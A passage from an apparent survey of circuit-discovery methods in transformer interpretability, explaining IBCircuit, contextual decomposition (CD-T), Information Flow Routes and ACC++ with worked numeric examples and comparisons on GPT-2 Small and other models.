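Here $h_i$ is the output of component $i$, and the noise has the same mean and variance as that component's outputs across a batch of texts. The weight $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation is 6 and the noise drawn for it is 4. With a weight of 0.9, the model receives 5.8, which is close to the original, while a weight of 0.1 gives 4.2, which is mostly noise.

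Training adjusts all the weights together. The objective keeps the noisy model's predictions close to the normal ones and, following the information bottleneck principle, penalises weights that let through more information than necessary. The components with the highest weights form the circuit. A similar formula with one weight per connection gives circuits made of connections, or edges.

The baseline is therefore a random vector that is typical of the batch, like the Gaussian replacement in the study of backup heads. The batch is the reference set, so choosing its texts raises the same problem as it does for mean ablation. Like random resampling, the noise can also contradict the rest of the text.

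Bian and colleagues compared their method with ACDC and attribution patching on GPT-2 Small:

| Test | Indirect object | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the heads in circuits from earlier studies | Better than the other methods | Worse than ACDC |
| Performance of small circuits of heads | Higher logit difference | Worse than ACDC |
| Performance of circuits of edges | Better than both | Better than both |

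They suggest that the greater-than task is harder for their method because it has many right answers. If so, ordinary text could cause similar difficulties, since it often has many acceptable continuations. They count a higher logit difference as better, even if it exceeds the full model's, but they also report the KL divergence from the full model.

Bian and colleagues tested the finished circuits by replacing everything outside them with activations from the usual counterfactual texts for both tasks. Their evidence that the search succeeds therefore depends on a second text, even though the search itself doesn't need one.

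### Following contributions through the model

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) introduces contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T). CD-T splits an activation into a relevant part, which comes from the component under study, and an irrelevant remainder, then calculates how both pass through the later layers. The relevant part of the output shows how much the component contributed. This requires a forward calculation but no gradients. Seth and colleagues include both CD-T and IBCircuit in CircuitKIT for data without counterfactuals.

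The split is exact where the model only adds vectors or multiplies them by fixed weights, since $W(r+s)=Wr+Ws$, but it is ambiguous where the model multiplies two activations, as many recent MLPs do. Suppose the two activations are 2 + 1 and 3 + 1, with the relevant part written first in each. Their product is 12, of which 6 comes from multiplying the relevant parts, 1 from multiplying the irrelevant parts, and 5 from multiplying relevant parts by irrelevant ones. There is more than one way to divide this 5 between relevant and irrelevant, and Seth and colleagues describe CircuitKIT's rule as an approximation.

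The baseline depends on the initial split. If a head's whole output counts as relevant, the baseline is an output of zero. If only its deviation from an average counts, the baseline is that average, and the researcher again needs a reference set.

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) also avoids pairs of texts. It measures how much each attention head contributes to the residual stream at each position and builds a graph of the important contributions. According to *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, this method tends to find more generic components and larger circuits than path patching, a form of patching that targets connections.

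An invented example suggests why. Head A adds 5 to a value on every text. Head B adds 2 if the text is about Rome and −2 if it is about Paris. On a text about Rome, A makes the larger contribution. Patching from a text about Paris gives A an effect of 0 and B an effect of −4, because only B distinguishes the cities. A component's contribution is the sum with its term minus the sum without it, so the implicit baseline is zero. Contributions therefore include whatever a component does on every text, as zero ablation does, so both methods suit the same questions.

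The authors of the multilingual study used both methods and report that the results agreed on their main claims, unless they note otherwise.

### Tracing attention in one run

ACC++, a method by Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, explains why a head attends from one token to another. Before normalisation, the attention score from token $d$ to token $s$ is

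$$x_d^\top\Omega\,x_s=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s)$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two tokens, and $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key weights. The right-hand side splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$. Each residual stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so one component's output along one of these directions is a possible signal to the head.

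ACC++ ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them, largest effect first, until the weight falls below a threshold. Suppose a head at the last "in" of the travel-blog sentence gives "Colosseum" a weight of 0.7. Removing one signal lowers this to 0.5, and removing a second lowers it to 0.2. With a threshold of 0.25, the method includes both signals in the trace. It then repeats the procedure for the attention heads that sent them. The trace starts from the components that directly affect the score of the predicted token.

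The baseline here is the same residual stream without the selected signals. Other tokens in the text also provide a contrast, because attention weights add up to 1. A signal that raises every token's score equally has no effect on the weights, so the method excludes it.

For indirect object sentences in GPT-2 Small, the average circuit has 85 nodes and 154 edges. Franco and colleagues report that their circuits overlap heavily with those from path patching, ACDC and edge attribution patching on tasks including this one and greater-than. Removing some of the signals often measurably affected the model's answer while barely changing the residual stream. However, the method selects signals for their effect on attention, and a change in attention doesn't necessarily change the output.

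Franco and colleagues also found differences between templates. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fall into two groups, depending on whether the recipient's or the giver's name comes first, and the fifteen wordings produced no clear subgroups. In Pythia-160M, the circuits are grouped mainly by wording. ACC++ uses no counterfactual, so the location of an edit can't explain these groups, though it might explain the groups of templates in the agreement task.

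Name mover head 9.9 belongs to the circuits for both name orders in GPT-2 Small, but it receives different signals in each. When the recipient comes second, four heads mark that name with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first, the signals relate to more general features of the sentence structure. A circuit that lists only components would not show this difference. The descriptions are less certain than the groups. 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B were interpretable by a test that compares each description with random text.

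These tests still use templates, but the method needs only one text, so it could run on the unedited travel-blog sentence. Its main limitation there would be that ACC++ can identify an MLP that sent a signal to an attention head but doesn't trace what caused the MLP to produce that signal. If an MLP adds the information that the Colosseum is in Rome, the trace stops at that MLP.
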